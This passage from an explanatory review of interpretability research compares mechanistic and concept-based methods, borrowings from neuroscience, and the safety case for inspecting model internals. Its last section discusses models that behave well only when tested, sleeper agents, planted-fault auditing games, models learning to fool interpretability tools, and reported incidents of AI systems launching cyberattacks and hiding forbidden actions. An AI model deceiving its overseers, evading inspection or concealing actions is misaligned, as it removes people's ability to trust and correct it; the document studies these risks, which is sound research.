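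Sparse autoencoders find features without a list of human-chosen concepts. Barez and colleagues suggest that discovery may suit safety work better, because unforeseen failures are a core safety concern. But someone still has to name the features, and discovery is not limited to mechanistic research. Kim and colleagues proposed finding concepts automatically as future work, and concept-based researchers have since built methods that do so.

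### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

The most explicit attempt to fix the boundary came from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They cite Gieryn on boundary-work and mention the view that science is whatever scientists do, but then offer a technical definition instead. Mechanistic interpretability, they propose, produces explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable:

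- A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. It is not about the larger system around the network, such as a chatbot with a search tool.
- An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, they have described a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
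- A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a process from start to finish without gaps. A metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate harder and move apart. The law that all metals expand when heated doesn't describe the process, and neither does a correlation or a purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood.
- A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong.

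Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this definition to separate mechanistic interpretability from concept-based interpretability, which they class as not causal-mechanistic. They insist that they are not judging the worth of concept-based work and only want to avoid "calling daffodils tulips".

They acknowledge that the definition's focus on models is a historical accident, and that researchers could also look for causal mechanisms in whole systems. They also admit, in an appendix, that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real. Their answer adapts Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. They argue that an explanation is probably close to the truth if it correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer and interventions confirm it. Their example, which may meet this standard, is an account of how a small network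 does modular arithmetic, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. They concede that some other mechanistic explanations do less well.

### Testing the definition

Probes, steering vectors and labeled autoencoder features all concern the model itself and lead to claims that evidence could refute. It is harder to say whether they are causal-mechanistic.

A probe alone doesn't explain a model's behavior, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change the output, for example to make the model more polite. If the output does become more polite, the researcher has found a cause but doesn't know the steps between adding the vector and the change in output, so the explanation is incomplete.

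A label on an autoencoder feature usually summarizes the texts in which the feature is active, so it describes a correlation, as a probe does. A researcher who turns the feature up and watches the output is using it as a steering vector. The feature becomes part of a causal-mechanistic explanation only when someone traces what activates it and what it does in later layers, and a researcher could trace a TCAV direction in the same way. A strict reading of the definition would exclude much of what researchers now call mechanistic.

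Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give three tests for whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about it. The model must do worse if someone removes that information. And a researcher must be able to make the model mistake an input without the property for one that has it.

The "outdoor" direction in the toy network passes all three tests. Neuron 1 carries the information, and the network misfiles "rain" without that neuron. Setting the neuron to 1 for a message containing only "invoice" sends that message to Weather. The tests can rule out a direction that has no effect, but they can't show whether "outdoor" is the right name for a direction that has one. Labels on autoencoder features have the same problem.

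Barez and colleagues use a looser rule, counting work as mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. Steering vectors qualify, as do concept directions once someone has used them to change the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues class TCAV itself as correlational, which is debatable because the sensitivity it measures is the calculated effect of a very small intervention.

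### What happened when researchers compared them

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Google's open language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It drew 500 concepts from the existing labels of autoencoder features and assembled 144 training texts for each concept, half of which expressed it. Supervised methods learned a direction from these texts, while the autoencoders had already learned their features without labels.

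One task was to detect the concept in new texts, including some that used a related word in another sense. The score was the chance that a method rated a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The other task was to steer the model toward the concept while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score was zero if any of these was zero.

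| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, much as the stripe direction ran from one cluster's center to the other's. This simple method beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering. The probe was nearly the best at detection but did worse than the autoencoders at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may have little to do with the model's behavior.

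Much of the autoencoders' trouble with detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They acknowledge that the labels tended to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Counting words scored 0.914, so a method could detect concepts well without revealing much about the network. The benchmark also included only concepts that someone had already described, so it could not measure whether an autoencoder had found something new. Still, researchers had hoped to use autoencoders to steer toward known concepts, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results with them in 2025.

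Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered a partial rebuttal. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had put on their own posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and matched each tag to features that were active mostly in posts with that tag. Steering with the best matches came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, but prompting still did better. They kept only the 50 strongest matches, so their results are weak evidence about how well a typical feature steers. The results do show that some discovered features steer well, and Jørgensen and Hansen found these by starting with concepts that people had chosen.

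Jørgensen and Hansen think of an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. On that view, the main difference is that researchers choose a probe's label before training it and label an autoencoder's features afterward.

### New words for machine concepts

Kim, who had helped build TCAV around the user's concepts, later argued that those concepts are not enough. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim believe the general idea behind it is still unknown. Kim and other colleagues had also extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so at least some machine concepts are new to people but learnable.

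Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI's researchers found in 2017 and named the "sentiment neuron" because its activation matched fairly well how positive or negative a text was. The name encourages people to assume that the neuron tracks what they mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it tracks.

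They consider several objections. One is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, but they reply that it will widen once machines can do things people can't. Another is that existing words suffice if the descriptions are long enough. They answer that people wouldn't want to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't easily form "houseboat" from the description. They also point out to those who want a complete map of a model's circuits that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it.

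Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. To capture what the model itself rates as a good answer, they had the model, Gemma, score its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not". The difference is small, and most of their other experiments trained words for human concepts such as length.

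The follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), also mostly used concepts that people had chosen. For seven simple ones, such as flattery and short answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. A word trained to produce one-sentence answers gave a stranger result. When asked for synonyms of it, Gemma included "lack" in its list. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer", using the ordinary English word, then cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. The paper calls "lack" a machine-only synonym. This is modest evidence for the premise, since brevity is a familiar concept and only the word for it was odd.

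### How much of the line is technical

The main technical difference is whether researchers choose their concepts before looking inside the model. If they do, they can miss anything not on their list. Researchers who use an autoencoder can find something unexpected, but they can then misname it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that discovery also depends on human theory, because anyone who uses an autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. Circuit analysis also differs from TCAV in tracing a mechanism step by step, but most work on individual features doesn't do this either.

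Neither difference matches the division between the communities, whose members were often in contact. In 2017, Kim and colleagues thanked Chris Olah for code and his early work on meaningful channels inside networks. Wu and colleagues thanked the mechanistic researcher Neel Nanda for advice on choosing autoencoder features. Nanda also worked with Kim at Google DeepMind on *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which proposed models that help people understand them through conversation. They conceded that this approach would suit high-stakes work on possibly deceptive models less well, because it depends on the model's cooperation.

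The line is partly social, which is clearest in how researchers classify methods. In their 2026 overview, Barez and colleagues classify sparse autoencoders as mechanistic and probes as concept-based, adding that probes are not mechanistic without an intervention. By their own rule, an autoencoder feature that nobody has intervened on should be classified with probes.

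## What was taken from neuroscience and what was left

Mechanistic researchers stressed how their work differed from saliency maps and concept-based methods, but they also claimed a likeness to neuroscience. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah recalled that he had at first thought networks resembled brains only superficially. He changed his mind because his group kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. His latest example was the CLIP neurons that respond to both images and text. Neuroscientists had found such cells in people, including one that responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

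The comparison with neuroscience gave interpretability, a young field, the standing of an older science and some of its methods. But after decades of work neuroscientists had only begun to explain the brain, so Olah also argued that neural networks were much easier to study than brains.

### Tuning curves, lesions and sparse codes

Neuroscientists find out what a brain cell responds to by presenting many versions of a stimulus and plotting the cell's response to each, which produces a tuning curve. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. Olah's group ran the same kind of experiment when they rotated photographs to test their curve detectors.

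Many neurons respond to more than one feature. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that these polysemantic neurons in artificial networks have a counterpart in the brain, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Neuroscientists have argued that mixed selectivity is useful because it makes a population of cells more flexible and expressive. Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly treated the mixing as an obstacle and built tools to undo it.

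Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. Neuroscientists study patients with brain damage, or silence part of an animal's brain, to see which abilities fail. Interpretability researchers set a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and rerun the model. They can also replace activations with those from a different input, which is rarely possible in a brain.

If a lesion impairs one ability, that is weak evidence that the damaged part is specialized for it. A double dissociation is stronger evidence. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. The toy network that files messages has one. With Neuron 1 held at zero, "goal" scores zero for every folder, but "invoice" still goes to Accounts. With Neuron 2 held at zero, "invoice" no longer goes to Accounts, but "goal" still goes to Sport. A researcher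 who tested only those two words would call Neuron 1 the Sport neuron and Neuron 2 the Accounts neuron, and would miss that Weather depends on both.

The sparse autoencoder descends from a model of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex represents each scene with only a few active cells. They tested the idea with a program that rebuilt small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns, each with its own strength. Its training minimized much the same quantity as a sparse autoencoder's. The main difference is that the 1996 program searched for the best strengths for each patch, while a sparse autoencoder's encoder calculates them in one pass.

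The learned patterns were short edges at various angles, much like the edges that physiologists had found cells in animals respond to. Olshausen and Field could therefore check their result against measurements that were independent of their method. Researchers who train an autoencoder on a language model have no independent list of its features, so they lack the check that made the original result convincing.

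### Olah's list of advantages

Olah opened *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) by admitting that he knew little about neuroscience, then gave six reasons why his job was easier.

The first was that he could record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise, and collect more data later. With complete recordings, researchers can't blame a missing answer on cells nobody measured. But the recordings don't show which information the network uses. Neuroscientists can now read what a mouse sees or does from cells all over its brain, but as He and colleagues note, they haven't always shown that the animal's behavior depends on those cells.

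Olah's second advantage was that he knew all the weights. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which cells connect, and such a map wouldn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. Olah held that a patient reader can find algorithms in a network's weights, and the curve detectors are evidence for this in one small circuit. But the weights don't come with a description, and he admitted that reading them is tricky.

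Image networks like those Olah studied also reuse the same weights at every position in an image, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to examine. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones. People could look at all of those by hand, which they can't do for the neurons in a large language model.

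Fourth, researchers can start from random noise and adjust it until a neuron fires strongly. Olah valued this as causal evidence, since anything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron detects more than an ear. But Olah acknowledged that the picture also depends on constraints that researchers add. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups the method with saliency maps, among methods that can produce compelling pictures with only a weak connection to what the model computes.

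The fifth advantage was that researchers could intervene freely. They had removed trees from generated images by ablating neurons, and had made a game-playing program unable to detect one type of enemy. Such experiments show that a component matters, but not what it does. They can also exaggerate its role, and Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence one of the bird's song regions, its singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits. Ablation in a language model can instead understate a component's role, because later components partly compensate for its loss.

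Finally, researchers can all study the same artificial network, whereas laboratory animals die and no two have the same cells. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all knew one neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector. Detailed knowledge of one network may not apply to another, however, since even small animal circuits can perform the same function with different wiring. Outsiders also lose this advantage when a company lets them use a model but not inspect it.

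Olah also saw it as a bonus that studying artificial networks didn't require him to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment. But he thought people should ask at what point networks might themselves deserve moral concern.

Most of these advantages make data easier to collect. Two neuroscientists had tested four years earlier whether better data would be enough.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

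*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that calculates the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every signal, trace every connection and intervene freely. They also knew the right answer, because engineering students learn how a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that add or store numbers.

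The chip's three "behaviors" were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two. The transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, and have nothing to do with any particular game, but a researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

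Tuning curves were misleading too. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, yet none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted was directly involved in setting the brightness. They also condensed the activity of all the transistors into a few signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but the matches gave little insight into how the chip processes information.

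Jonas and Kording warned against generalizing too freely from a chip to a brain. They also thought they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Circuit researchers can often get closer to this by choosing a narrow task. By one standard Jonas and Kording discuss, someone understands a part if they can describe it accurately enough for a synthetic replacement to work. Olah's group came close to meeting this standard when they set a curve detector's weights by hand. The chip study is a more serious warning for researchers who stop after finding a neuron that responds to something or an ablation that breaks something.

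### Marr's three levels

Jonas and Kording also drew on the vision scientist David Marr, who held that we should explain any system that processes information at three levels. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register:

- The computational level is about what problem the system solves. The register adds, so 89 and 12 make 101.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and what steps it follows. It might add decimal digits from the right and carry the one, or it might work in binary, where the same sum is 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101.
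- The implementation level is about the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or transistors.

Someone who studies only the parts can't tell whether they are doing their job. Filing "goal" and "invoice" under Weather is a mistake because the toy network is supposed to sort messages by subject, which its weights don't show. Someone who studies only the task can't distinguish a machine that adds from one that has memorized a list of sums until a sum comes up that isn't on the list. Someone who knows the steps but not the parts doesn't know which weights to change.

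The levels of task and algorithm can be hard to separate. Image networks often recognize objects by texture, while people rely more on shape. As He and colleagues point out, we could call this a different algorithm for the same task, or say that the networks learned a different task from the one their engineers intended. Either way, researchers need careful tests of behavior to discover the difference.

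He and colleagues placed much of the interpretability research they reviewed at the implementation level, and called the computational level "relatively underexplored". Their main example is deception. Before looking for a circuit that makes a language model lie, researchers need to define lying for a model and find out which situations cause it. Otherwise they might find a circuit that produces honest mistakes instead. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, observed that critics of interpretability were raising problems that cognitive neuroscientists had already struggled with.

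### Networks as a test of neuroscience

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed that neuroscientists use artificial networks to find out which of their methods work. A researcher would apply a method to a trained network, use the result to form a hypothesis about how the network works, and then run the experiment that best tests it. If a method repeatedly led to correct hypotheses, researchers would have some reason to trust it. Networks are useful for this because almost any experiment can be run on them, while few neuroscientists can run the ideal experiment on a brain.

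Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip because they knew how it worked. Lindsay preferred a system that nobody yet understands, since researchers who know the answer can steer a method toward it without noticing. Lindsay worried that complex systems are "hard to understand, but they are easy to find stories in". The same worry is behind the later comparison of interpretability to scanning a dead salmon.

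Neuroscientists had long assumed that sharply tuned cells were important to a brain region's function. Studies of artificial networks had already cast doubt on this assumption. They found that the tuning of single neurons mattered much less to performance than expected, and that strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. Lindsay traced the emphasis on single cells partly to old equipment, which could record only one cell at a time.

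### The Lisbon keynote

Researchers have since brought methods from interpretability back to neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) used mechanistic methods to study models that turn brain activity into speech. But the two fields have also grown apart, as the neuroscientist David Sussillo describes in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026).

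In March 2026 Olah asked neuroscientists for help, speaking by video link to COSYNE, the annual computational and systems neuroscience conference, in Lisbon. He asked that the talk not go online, but a neuroscientist in the audience described it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026).

By this account, Olah began by listing his fears, including AI weapons and dictatorships that rely on AI, and said that people had "two to three years" to make a difference. He then discussed Anthropic's research on language models, including the patterns of activation it had linked to emotions. He argued that brains and language models both have neurons, and that anyone who can't understand language models, the easier system, probably won't understand the brain. Near the end, he showed a picture of the physicist Enrico Fermi fleeing Europe with his family and said he felt a kinship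 with Fermi.

Olah's audience applauded an openly hostile question, and some people posted memes in the conference chat that one attendee thought were in poor taste. The neuroscientist who wrote the account largely accepted Olah's technical arguments but thought he had misjudged his listeners. Scientists who want to understand intelligence in general have mostly moved to AI, where there is much more money. Those who remain in neuroscience tend to care about animals and brains, and the writer was still more interested in the intelligence of worms.

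The writer also found Olah's talk of a deadline exasperating and can't speak for the 1,366 people at the conference. The applause is better evidence because it came from others. In Abbott's terms, Olah was asking the audience to work in his field's jurisdiction, on a problem he had already decided on, when many of them had chosen a different one.

### Which questions received less attention

He and colleagues also recommend four questions that the zoologist Niko Tinbergen asked about animal behavior: what mechanism produces it, how it develops, what purpose it serves, and how it evolved. Mechanistic researchers have concentrated on the first question.

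Concern about safety could partly explain why mechanistic researchers gave less attention to behavior. Researchers who fear that a model will behave well only while someone is testing it have a reason to look inside it. But they still need to know what kind of behavior they are trying to explain, as the example of deception shows. Mechanistic researchers could also leave behavioral testing to the many other researchers who were doing it.

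The focus on safety is a poor explanation for the neglect of population dynamics, the way the activity of many cells changes together over time. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements. When experimenters briefly silenced the area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover in time. Each half could restore the other's activity, which tuning curves for single cells would not have revealed. Olah's group had less reason to study dynamics because the network they chose, InceptionV1, passes an image through its layers once, with no loops, and so has no ongoing activity of this kind.

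Some mechanistic researchers are now returning to single neurons. Cammarata, who worked on the original circuits research, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in language models are also "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". These results weaken the case for assuming that researchers must disentangle every network before they can interpret it. They don't prove that the single neuron is the best unit of explanation, because a neuron can be easy to describe and still matter little to the task.

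Development and environment are the clearest gaps in what interpretability took from neuroscience. In *Interpretability* (2026), Batson, who works at Anthropic, compares trained networks to living things, which are shaped by the world they evolved in and by accidents along the way. He acknowledges that researchers lack a strong theory of how the data, the model and the training procedure produce the structures they find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that mathematical theories of learning could help explain how mechanisms develop. Some researchers already study training and call their work developmental interpretability. In 2021, Olah speculated that features compete during training as species compete for a niche.

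The safety aim gave researchers a reason to start with finished models. Neel Nanda told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that he wanted interpretability to do "model biology" and "tell us, should we be concerned or not". A researcher can try to answer that question without knowing how training shaped the model. But a developer who knew how deception arises in training might be able to prevent it, so the safety aim is also a reason to study how models develop during training.

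Researchers also had reasons other than safety to concentrate on single units. Neuroscientists did so for decades because of their equipment. Olah's group could record every neuron at once but still began with single neurons, because they were easy to turn into pictures and neuroscientists had already taught people to study them.

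## The argument that AI safety requires looking inside models

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes the mechanistic field by its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and by its concern with safety. The case for connecting the two has four premises:

1. A model could behave well when people test it and badly later.
2. The difference would show in the model's internals.
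3. Researchers can learn to read those internals reliably enough to notice.
4. They can learn to do it before anyone builds a model so dangerous that they need to.

Researchers who accept these premises also have reasons to prioritize deception over everyday error, large language models over medical ones, and complete explanations over partial ones.

### How the argument developed

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger recorded an early version of this argument in *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), after long conversations with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Olah commented that the post was a pretty accurate description of his views.

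Olah saw four benefits. The most important was a "mulligan", a golf term for a second try. Developers would inspect a finished model before releasing it and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. Engineers could also design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. Finally, people could use a model as a microscope, reading what it had learned about the world without letting it act. The chess concepts that Kim and her colleagues took from AlphaZero are a small example of this.

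Hubinger added that the mulligan, or second chance, would help only if the model wasn't trying to deceive the inspection tools. So in 2019 the main benefit was catching ordinary failures, such as a model learning a convenient substitute for the goal its developers intended.

Deception became more prominent later. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah worried about models that do the right thing for the wrong reasons. He thought language models already lied in a sense, since they sometimes gave a wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly when it was phrased differently. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, included deception as a separate entry in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), a list of 19 arguments he had heard for why the research would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In April 2025, Anthropic's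 chief executive published *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025), in which deception and the pursuit of power were his main examples of what developers needed to see. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that would reveal such tendencies along with many other faults.

### Good behavior in tests

Someone who tested the toy network only with one-word messages would miss its mistake with "goal" and "invoice". With three words there are only seven possible messages, so a tester could try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ messages that are ten tokens long. Testers can't try them all, and as Olah told 80,000 Hours, they can only choose cases they have thought of.

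A deceptive model would be harder to test, because it could behave well whenever it recognized a test. Amodei compared questioning such a model to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. He acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real use, only experiments in which researchers had steered the training somewhat artificially. Lindsey (2026) has since reported for Anthropic's team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents show that models can misbehave in use and try to hide it, but they don't establish that any model had a long-term plan against its developers.

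A model can also pass a test and fail later without any deception. For example, the pneumonia model that Lipton described was accurate but would have harmed asthma patients in use. A researcher worried about misleading test results in general would have good reason to study models like this one, which work from tables of patient records, while one worried about deception would study the most capable language models instead.

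Everyday errors also seemed fixable without looking inside the model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025), gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without needing to find a circuit, as far as the public knows.

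### Whether deception would show inside

Nanda expected that it would, because training corrects a model's outputs but ordinarily gives no feedback on how the model represents its thoughts, and so doesn't teach it to disguise them. He wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss.

This reason fails if developers train the model on what the tools find. Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, the examples that engineers keep out of training so that they can accurately measure what a model has learned. He advised developers not to train production models against interpretability results, and not to check those results too often during one training run, because each check leaks a little information into the training. His advice conflicts with Olah's hope of rewarding models for good reasoning.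 Olah and his co-authors had warned of this danger in 2018, when they wrote that a model might learn to fool them by looking right in their interface. People in a discussion group that Nanda ran disagreed with him about this, because they thought that using the tools in training might stop deception early, since a model would have to be a clumsy deceiver before it became a skilled one.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie raised a different problem in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the most extensive attack on the argument from within AI safety. He quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception, just as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for finding itself in a jungle. A model might behave well under supervision because that is generally a good policy, and form a harmful plan only when it had the chance, so inspecting it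 before then would reveal no plan.

Segerie also objected to listing a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that activates on guns may belong to a system that detects guns to report them, and a feature for lies may help a model understand a novel. This is a good objection to relying on feature labels, but it is weaker against circuit analysis, which could show what the model does with the feature.

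Researchers have tested the premise mainly by planting a fault in a model and looking for it. In Olah's "auditing game", one researcher altered an image network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A colleague then had to identify the change from the network's internals alone. Amodei described a later version at Anthropic, in which one team gave a language model a hidden fault and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. In a later review of his own post, Segerie was surprised by how well simple probes had caught "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. He wanted to know whether the probes would also work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Tests with planted faults can't answer that question, because the training that produces the faults may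 leave clearer traces than deception that develops on its own.

### Whether anyone can read a whole network

According to Hubinger, Olah differed from many people in AI safety mainly in believing that very strong interpretability was possible. He imagined translating a network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, explained in the comments that "faithful" meant the readable version could replace the original with no loss of accuracy.

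Olah also expected the task to get easier for a while as models improved. He thought very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. More capable models would have clearer concepts, until they passed roughly human level and their concepts became alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. Daniel Filan objected in his review of the post that clear concepts may still be hard to find. People have concepts that other people understand easily, but neuroscientists can't recover all of them from the wiring of a brain.

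Researchers looking for deception have reason to want complete explanations. One circuit that makes a model lie would be enough to reject the model, but finding no such circuit in half of the network proves little about the other half. In replies to Segerie, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought success would require being able to explain almost any part of a model, picked at random. The explanations would have to be good enough that a model built from them would perform as well as the original would if trained with 90% of the computing power. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expected the explanation to run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He estimated that the work on curve detectors had explained about half of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but probably much less than 10% by his stricter standard.

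Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that the whole approach was mistaken in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Complex systems have properties that are hard to explain from their smallest parts, which is why meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

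Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task. The components they found explained less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly.

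The argument about length isn't decisive, because Olah never promised an explanation that would fit in a paragraph. Engineers maintain Linux by reading the part they need, without keeping all of it in mind. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, since deception could be one of them. Potts replied to skeptics that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists aren't discouraged by studying harder systems. That reply doesn't settle whether a complete explanation of a network would be usable.

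Hendrycks and Hiscott still supported looking inside models. They recommended representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks had helped develop this method, so he had a stake in the comparison. They disagreed with Olah about whether researchers must build up an explanation from neurons and circuits.

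More recent work is encouraging about researchers' ability to describe models, but less so about the reliability of their methods. Cammarata holds that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in altered models. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

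### Whether there is time

In 2021, the largest circuit Olah's group had carefully understood was probably still the curve circuit, which had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah hoped to close this gap, a factor of several million, by finding recurring patterns and larger structures, and by employing many people if necessary. By 2025, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's.

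Amodei gave two forecasts in the same essay. He expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he bet that interpretability would become a true MRI for AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. If both forecasts were right, interpretability could arrive several years too late. He described the situation as a race. To help win it, he said other companies should invest more in interpretability, and he argued that restrictions on selling chips to China might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability research. Anthropic set itself the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In December 2026, Lindsey's team announced that it had moved away from seeking full understanding toward research that could help within 6 to 18 months.

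Segerie instead saw the shortage of time as a reason to slow AI development down. He feared that interpretability encouraged people to think they must build dangerous AI and then make it safe. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied that making AI safe by design would also require understanding what goes on inside networks. Both sides also had to consider whether interpretability would speed up AI. Olah thought it probably would, but bet the benefits would outweigh this. Segerie at first thought useful results might be too dangerous to publish, but later decided he had probably been wrong.

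The deadline also affects whom the explanations are for. An audit before release is for the developer, who has the model and can still discard it, while an explanation for someone refused a loan comes after release. Amodei mentioned laws that require lenders to explain mortgage decisions, but as an obstacle to using AI. He added that Anthropic hoped for a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. None of the 19 entries on Nanda's list was about explaining a decision to the person it affects. The list did include helping regulators and letting companies check one another's models, but those two came last when members of his discussion group quickly rated the entries.

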